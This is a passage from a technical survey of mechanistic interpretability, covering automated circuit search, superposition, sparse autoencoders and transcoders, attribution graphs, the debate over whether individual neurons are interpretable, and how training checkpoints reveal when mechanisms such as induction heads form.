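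CD-T reproduced the behaviour well, although its top 15 components included none of the known heads and twelve were MLP layers. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLP layers, but they showed that the model can't do the task without them. The standard circuit lists only heads, so a method gets no credit for finding MLP layers. The two score columns also differ greatly for EAP-GP, which is one reason later checks should not rely on a single faithfulness score.

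For many users, the more useful part of the library may be its data preparation. EAP subtracts internal values position by position, so the two prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens. CircuitKIT discards pairs that don't line up and can generate contrasting prompts by swapping a name or another key word. Before the search starts, it also checks whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the pairs produce a clear difference in the metric.

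In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem of backups. Patching the name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the metric by 0.14, and patching the backups lowered it by 0.74, which made the backups look about five times as important as the heads they stand in for. The researchers then repeated the test while holding different sets of later components at their original values to stop them compensating. The effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

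The search method JuntaLearner patches several attention heads at once. It learns which heads to include, starting with large sets to find effects that appear only in combination, then shrinking the sets to separate their members. The researchers compared it with other methods on five tasks in three models. They measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they removed the circuit, then subtracted the average damage to other tasks, because removing a generally useful head would disrupt almost any task. The score has a maximum of 1 and gives more weight to small circuits.

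With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.47 for exact patching of single heads and 0.45 for EAP. Using the best setting for each task raised JuntaLearner's score to 0.54, but the other methods had no such tuning, so that comparison favours JuntaLearner. Accounting for combinations therefore improved the average score only slightly. The gain in speed was clearer on Llama-3.1 8B, where JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97, but exact patching was faster on the smaller models.

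In the same study, the ranking of methods depended heavily on the score used. The learned method from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) had a higher CPR on MIB than JuntaLearner, but mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD.

### What an automated search leaves to people

All these algorithms automate the patching and selection, but the researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the metric and the units. The same is true of *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search the connections.

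Choosing a behaviour to trace is difficult. IOI has one right answer and a fixed sentence structure, but a broad behaviour can involve much of the model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traced how a model refuses requests, and a direct search needed 21,605 connections to reach 86.5% faithfulness. Splitting the search into two stages that met at layer 15 roughly halved the number of connections. Averaging over a set of prompts also assumes that the model handles them all the same way. If it uses one method for half of them and another for the rest, the search may return a mixture that describes neither method.

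Researchers also have to decide when a circuit is good enough. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ran EAP-IG on four models to find how they represent the difference between living and non-living things, and accepted the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. A threshold of 95% would probably have given larger circuits, and the method doesn't determine which threshold is correct. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) makes the related point that a search must find good candidates, and the score must also rank the better one higher.

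Most of the ingenuity in the IOI study went into the final step, interpretation. Patching gave Wang and colleagues a list of heads with large effects. They had to suspect that some of these heads were copying names, and design a test for it, before they could call them name movers. They also had to know about induction already to identify the induction heads. They still could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

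## Searching through learned features and neurons

The circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" consists only of attention heads, and the MLP layers it depends on remain unexplained. Neurons are the obvious units to search in an MLP layer, but they work poorly when each responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known case, one neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A search for car detectors would give this neuron a middling score because it also responds to cats. If the model spreads information about cars over twenty mixed neurons, a search could test every neuron and still miss the mechanism, because none of them may stand out and ablating any one of them also damages something else.

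From about 2023, most researchers trained a second network to split the model's internal vectors into units that are easier to interpret. In late 2026, researchers at the AI startup Goodfire argued that this step is mostly unnecessary because the model's own neurons are already interpretable.

### Superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons, or more than its vectors have dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$ for any fixed tolerance.

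For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes both errors. If the first two features are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. This is plausible for language, since most texts mention neither Dallas nor acetylcholine.

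A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. A model with two neurons and two features might store the features along the diagonals, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. A reader's comment on the post adds that a model may use concepts that people don't recognise. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics could look at a direction that tracks entropy and see only unrelated examples.

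### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes an internal vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Each $f_i$ is the activity of one feature, and $d_i$ is its direction. Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

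$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term keeps the reconstructed vector close to the original, and the second pushes most activities to zero. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every activity tiny and every direction long. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

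This objective doesn't measure which features the model uses, so minimising it can shrink or remove features that are present. Suppose a vector contains a single feature with strength 4, along a direction of length 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The autoencoder minimises $(4-f)^2 + f$, which gives $f = 3.5$ instead of 4. With the same $\lambda$, it sets any feature weaker than 0.5 to zero.

Suppose that "red" and "square" are perpendicular features, each with strength 1, that often occur together. Using separate entries for them incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a combined "red square" entry reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of only $\sqrt2\,\lambda$. An autoencoder with spare capacity will therefore tend to learn the combination even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

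A transcoder has the same design as an autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its input, it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore imitates the layer's computation, which makes connections between features easier to trace. With autoencoders before and after an MLP layer, one feature's influence on another passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons and changes with the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the direct connection from a feature that writes $d_i$ to a later feature that reads along $e_j$ is the dot product $e_j\cdot d_i$, which is the same on every prompt.

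In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced this design and applied it to an 18-layer model. A feature that would otherwise recur in several successive layers needs to appear only once, so the resulting diagrams are smaller.

### From one prompt to a circuit

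A feature-based search with transcoders has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text, save the input and output of each MLP layer, and train the dictionary on them.
2. Label the features. A person or a language model looks at the texts on which each feature is most active and the tokens whose logits it raises, then writes a short description.
3. Choose a prompt and build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output.
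4. Remove the parts with little influence and group features that have similar roles.
5. Change the grouped features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The third step needs a stand-in for the model whose parts are all readable. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two versions. A full replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output, so errors build up from layer to layer. A local replacement model adds the missing error back for the chosen prompt, which makes its output match the original exactly. Attribution graphs use the local version and also hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a sum of separate contributions, and the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

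$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total strength of the paths between them on this prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this kind of linearity to find circuits with one forward and one backward pass.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's companion paper, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the logit of "Austin", while a weaker path ran directly from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers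 replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step was therefore part of the computation, and the researchers found it without having to guess in advance which components held it.

The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, their diagrams covered only a fraction of what the model was doing.

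Some of the graph's gaps come from its design. Because it holds attention patterns fixed, it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. For an induction head, this leaves out how the head selects a position, which is the interesting part of its work. The errors that the local replacement model adds back appear as unexplained nodes. Inactive features don't appear at all, although the reason a feature stayed inactive may explain an answer. Grouping features also requires judgement, since someone has to decide that forty features all mean roughly "Texas".

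Anthropic worked on two of these problems in July 2025. According to the summaries on its Transformer Circuits Thread, one paper explained attention patterns by interactions between features and added this information to the graphs, while another used a toy model to study how transcoders go wrong. A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately but compute it differently from the layer. This is hard to notice because training rewards accurate output however it is computed. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode also replicated and extended the method, and jointly published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features.

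### Searching without a chosen behaviour

An attribution graph still starts from a prompt that somebody picked. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed that choice by having a program find the behaviours as well:

1. Collect many places in ordinary text where the model predicts the next token correctly and with confidence.
2. Turn each place into a vector that records how the model made the prediction, such as which features were active or how the loss would respond to changes in the weights.
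3. Cluster the vectors, so that predictions the model seems to make in the same way end up together.
4. Find a circuit for each cluster with gradient-based attribution.

The gradient version compares predictions $i$ and $j$ by the angle between their gradients:

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta\, L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on prediction $i$ and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A high similarity means that the same small change to the weights would improve or damage both predictions. Clustering by active features alone tends to group texts by topic. A recipe and a contract share little vocabulary, but the model may use the same parts to predict the next step number in one and the next clause number in the other, and the gradients can reveal this.

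Marks and colleagues ran the procedure on a small model, Pythia-70M, and produced thousands of circuits. One cluster contained places where the model continues a numbered sequence. The procedure's main advantage over a detector or a task with prepared prompts is that nobody had to suspect beforehand that the model treats such sequences specially.

A cluster alone doesn't establish a mechanism. The clustering program returns clusters even when the data have no natural groups, and someone has to choose how many. Clusters also don't come with contrasting prompts, so researchers usually set features to zero instead. The search then finds everything that supports the prediction, including general features that support almost any prediction. Somebody still has to read thousands of circuits or choose which ones to test.

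The later *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) takes one neuron at a time and traces, in each context, which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. It then clusters these small circuits, and each cluster is a candidate for one of the neuron's functions. Another line of work decomposes the model's weights into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any given input. This approach also doesn't require choosing a behaviour to study in advance, and it has been extended to models as large as GPT-2.

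### Doubts about learned features

Every result from a dictionary depends on whether its features belong to the model or to the procedure that produced them. One early complaint was that the dictionaries leave out too much. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out on the forum LessWrong that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made this damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale. A circuit across several layers needs several dictionaries, so the damage could be greater. The local replacement model avoids the damage on a single prompt by adding the error back, but nobody can interpret that error.

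In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and scored the features by how well a language model's descriptions predicted when they would be active. The scores were similar to those for trained models. A high score therefore can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

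Text itself has a sparse structure, which partly explains this result. A random network still receives a different vector for each token, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature in it, such as one for the word "Dallas". Heap and colleagues found signs, however, that features from trained models were more abstract. The objection is also weaker against a feature that has passed an intervention test. A random network has not learned any state capitals, so swapping its features could not change its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Researchers should therefore run the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the model and discount any measure on which the two look alike.

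Dictionaries also differ from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The dictionaries had about 131,000 features each and shared only around 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Interventions can still succeed, because two dictionaries can divide the same region differently and both allow a researcher to swap Texas for California. But a count of how many features a model has for some subject may be specific to one training run, and a feature missing from one dictionary may appear in the next.

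### Connections with no useful effect

If a dictionary were perfect, a researcher could try to skip the prompts and read the connections between features directly, as a wiring diagram of the whole model. But all the connections pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. The model therefore can't set the connections independently, and some are large only as a side effect of others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, identified this as a central obstacle and said that avoiding it was their main reason for studying single prompts.

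*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports such connections in a trained model. The model is a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The direct path from the current token to the next-token logits contains about 16.8 million token-to-token connections, but the two matrices that produce them have only about 2.1 million parameters. When the researchers wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits, the model's 2.9 million parameters expanded to about 331 million.

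In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts a final "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path, the strongest connection from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three paths.

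To sort the connections, Turner and colleagues measure two things. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove a connection, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities $p$, for better or worse. If $a$ is the vector of amounts it adds to the logits,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

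For a connection that adds $a$ to the logit of a single token with probability $p$, the variance is $a^2p(1-p)$. Adding 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million gives an effectiveness of about 0.0000125. Adding 0.5 to a token with a probability of 30% gives 0.026, about 2,100 times as much. A large connection can therefore have almost no effect when its token is improbable, as with "utions", which other paths push down.

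Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Ranking connections by raw size worked much worse. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the ranking. About 48% of a random sample of connections had positive average helpfulness, so even a one-layer model was left with tens of millions of connections to interpret. By a more lenient standard, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections carry 90% of the total helpfulness.

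Anyone who reads a circuit off a dictionary's connections should therefore check that each connection affects the output on real text. Turner and colleagues suspect that further progress needs a better set of units, because better scoring can't remove the connections that help. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a transcoder trained with most of its connections forced to exactly zero. This gives a global diagram with no arbitrary cutoff, but adds another constraint that the original model didn't have. Turner and colleagues cite Drori's related work on models trained with mostly zero weights, which found that small, readable circuits can misrepresent what the model does.

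### The case for ordinary neurons

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, challenged the reason for building dictionaries. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) re-examines the example that introduced superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Cammarata also found that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review.

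The essay's best evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and data but with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. If models use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things instead.

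This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1's neurons, but it is less informative about language models, which have to store a huge number of separate facts. For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits count each sign of a neuron's activation, or "pole", separately, because a neuron in a modern language model can either add its vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

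Earlier estimates were far lower. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the same year an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Models and tools have improved since then, but the standard for interpretability has also changed. Cammarata focuses on strong activations and counts many apparently unrelated uses as offshoots of a single job, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy", later responded to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history makes the connection clear, but a rater who saw only the final examples might well call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as a single thing and presents them as a rough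 guide.

Tigges and colleagues tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks, called experts. They ran three tests:

- **Sparsity.** For each token, they kept the most active neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%.
- **Number of jobs.** They clustered each neuron's small circuits as described above. Most neurons had a single cluster, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.
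- **Descriptions.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

In another test of the descriptions, the second model predicted a neuron's activity token by token. Replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This figure covers only strong activations, so it doesn't mean the descriptions capture 73% of what neurons do. Random text is also an easy comparison. A description that mentions only American geography would distinguish text that activates a Colorado neuron from random text, but not from text that activates a Utah neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely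 polysemantic.

Marks and colleagues had earlier needed far more neurons than features to explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, which was a reason to prefer dictionaries. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour on the same benchmark. It also found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and showed that steering them changes the answer. A search through neurons would therefore have found something much like the Dallas circuit, without the need to train a dictionary.

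In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream instead of by what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs make it look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. A search that tests neurons one at a time could therefore still miss how a model stores a fact.

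### Replies to the neuron studies

Several researchers thought the conclusions went too far. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processing. Hilton and Cammarata can both be right, because someone could know what each of a million neurons responds to and still understand little about how they work together.

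The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), examines sparsity by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rose in every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
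|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a search, the number of neurons matters more than the share, because nobody can read an explanation of one token that involves 286,000 neurons, however clear each one is. A particular behaviour may need far fewer, as with the 100 neurons for verb agreement, so these results are a bigger problem for interpreting the whole model than for tracing one circuit.

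The model that Tigges and colleagues tested may also make neurons look better than they are. It has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. It is unclear whether this holds for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

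A 2.9% rise in loss is also not obviously small. In early studies of scaling, loss fell roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that rule, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training the model with a little over half the compute. That is much less damage than Bushnaq described for autoencoders, but the discarded activity clearly contributes to the model's predictions.

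The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation is most useful when a model receives unusual input, and suggests repeating the tests on nonsense, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron may do one thing on ordinary web pages and another on these inputs, just as the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons depended on which texts researchers used.

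Considering neurons and the residual stream separately makes much of the dispute over superposition easier to settle. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the stream because every layer has to write to it, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The evidence from Turner and colleagues fits this view. The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" runs between two tokens with undisputed meanings and passes through no neuron or learned feature. Even if every neuron had a single clear function, a researcher who read the connections between neurons directly from the weights would face the same problem.

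Neurons are now a sensible starting point for a search because they need no training and are the same for everyone who studies the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare neurons with trained tools on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

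## Using the course of training to find mechanisms

The searches described so far examine a finished model. Training offers another source of clues, because developers can save checkpoints, copies of the weights at chosen moments, and researchers can compare them. If a model suddenly gets better at some kind of prediction, a mechanism may have formed at that time. The search can then concentrate on what changed:

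1. Save checkpoints throughout training, or use a model whose developers have published them.
2. Make the same measurement at every checkpoint, such as the loss on a fixed set of texts.
3. Find where the measurement changes abruptly.
4. List the predictions and components that changed most over that interval.
5. Ablate or patch those components to see whether they produce the new behaviour.

### The turn in the training path

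Olsson and colleagues compared checkpoints of 34 transformers. They picked 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded each checkpoint's loss on every token. Each checkpoint's losses define a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and a training run is a path through that space. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the points differ most, so the path can be drawn on a page.

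Suppose we tracked the losses on only two tokens, one that ends a common phrase and one that repeats a name from earlier in its text. The losses are 10 and 10 at the first checkpoint, 4 and 9 at the second, and 4 and 3 at the third. Their average falls fairly steadily, from 10 to 6.5 to 3.5. But when the two losses are plotted against each other, the path runs mostly along one axis and then turns sharply towards the other, because the model has started to learn something different.

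In every model with more than one layer, the real path turned between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which is 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. In-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, rose in the same window from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. It then stayed there for the rest of training, whatever the size of the model. This means that the probability a model typically gave the 500th token rose from at most 1.16 times that of the 50th to about 1.5 times.

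The loss curve also has a bump in this window and flattens steadily everywhere else. A visible bump is unusual because the loss averages over many thousands of tokens. Learning arithmetic, for example, would hardly move it.

The last step was to find which tokens the model now predicted better or worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes were at repeated tokens. The model got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The second change is more informative because a head that copies whatever followed a token's previous occurrence would make "Potter" harder to predict, while better general knowledge of English would not.

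No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window, but all the models, apart from some small ones trained on a different dataset, saw the same tokens in the same order. The team also had a detector for induction heads, so it could check directly that they formed at this time. Someone looking for an unknown mechanism would have only the list of changed predictions and would still have to work out what connects them. The timing alone also doesn't establish that induction heads cause in-context learning.

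### Having a checkpoint at the right time

The window falls elsewhere in other training runs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of texts per update) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens per text). Induction heads appeared after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

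training tokens. The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference. With 1,024 tokens per text, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens for batches of 16 texts and about 410 million for batches of 512.

This helps to decide which checkpoints to use. Pythia, a family of open models made for studying training, was trained on batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each. For batches of this size, the formula predicts the change at around update 390, between Pythia's checkpoints at updates 256 and 512. Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia to be the only available family with early enough checkpoints. The first checkpoint of the OLMo family comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed. For most other models, the only option is to train a similar one from scratch.

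### Why induction heads appear suddenly

Comparing checkpoints shows which changes happen together, but not which depend on each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested for such dependence by intervening during training. Their method, which they call clamping, holds some internal values at what a finished induction circuit would produce while the rest of the model learns.

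Their two-layer transformers received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to predict that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. At first the model stalled at 50% accuracy, because it had learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

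Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five steps, two for the previous-token head (attending and copying) and three for the induction head (reading from the right parts of the residual stream, matching, and copying the label). They then supplied different steps ready-made and watched how the model learned the others.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
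| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a jump over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A jump over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of labels | The previous-token head and matching | A short plateau, then a jump over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
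| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The model therefore has to learn the previous-token head, the matching and the copying. It learns matching or copying smoothly if it has already learned the other two, and the jump comes from learning them together. Earlier explanations concentrated on finding the right token, on the assumption that copying it was easy.

A simple product shows why this happens. Suppose a model has to learn three numbers whose product is 1, with loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Training changes $a$ at the rate

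$$bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Each part gets almost no training signal until the others work, and then they speed each other up. Singh and colleagues use a version of this model with vectors in place of single numbers.

Clamping can also explain why the heads form later in some cases. More kinds of character delayed them because matching took longer to learn, and more labels delayed them because copying took longer to learn.

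The same experiments cast doubt on one explanation of backup heads. "Interpretability in the Wild", which traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout might have caused them. Singh and colleagues trained without dropout and still found plenty of redundancy. The strongest induction head reached about 98% accuracy alone, and the other heads together reached about the same accuracy without it.

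Clamping requires a good understanding of the finished mechanism and a new training run for each test, so it is better for analyzing a known mechanism than for finding a new one. The task was also small and artificial, and language models may learn the same parts in a different order or with different bottlenecks.

### Changes that the loss curve hides

Most mechanisms leave no visible bump in the overall loss curve, since many small jumps at different times can average into a smooth one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports this in a version of BERT, whose predictions of short phrases improved in clear jumps while its overall loss fell gradually. According to the paper, widely spaced checkpoints can also make separate jumps look simultaneous.

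Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for the hidden jumps by splitting the loss in two ways. They follow each example separately, and they divide every change in its loss among the directions in which the weights moved. For an example $x$, a direction $b$ and weights $\theta_t$ at checkpoint $t$, the main part of the change is

$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

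The first factor is how steeply the loss on this example changes along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. Examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction go into one cluster. This can separate two skills that the model learns at the same time if they depend on different directions.

In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that involve carrying a one. Carries made up at most 51% of any cluster, compared with 97% when the curves were split by direction. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the clusters included "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

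These clusters are groups of predictions, and researchers still have to find the model components that produce them. The method also discards about half the tokens for each direction, because movement in that direction made them harder to predict. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the losses every 20 training steps, which would take a lot of compute for a large model. If a mechanism grows gradually in every direction, no split of the loss will show a jump.

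Learned features can also help date a change. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and found fairly clear points at which features for particular concepts emerged. But the features an autoencoder learns vary between its training runs, so a feature may be missing at an early checkpoint only because the autoencoder failed to learn it.

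### How freely the weights can vary

The local learning coefficient measures how much the weights near a trained solution can vary without raising the loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced it, based on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained model's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

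$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss is $w^2$ for a single weight $w$, the allowed interval has length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. If the loss is $w^4$, the valley has a flatter bottom and $\lambda = \tfrac14$. With two weights and a loss of $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount changes nothing. Only one combination matters, and $\lambda$ is ½ instead of 1.

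A low coefficient therefore means that the weights have a lot of freedom, and in this sense the solution is simple. Specifying the weights takes $\lambda$ more bits each time the permitted rise in loss is halved. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates of the coefficient across the Pythia models closely track how far the models can be compressed.

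Nobody can calculate this volume for millions of weights. Instead, a program takes a random walk around the trained weights $w^*$, with a preference for low loss, and records how much higher the loss $\ell$ is on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\big)$$

The number $n\beta$ sets how strong the preference is.

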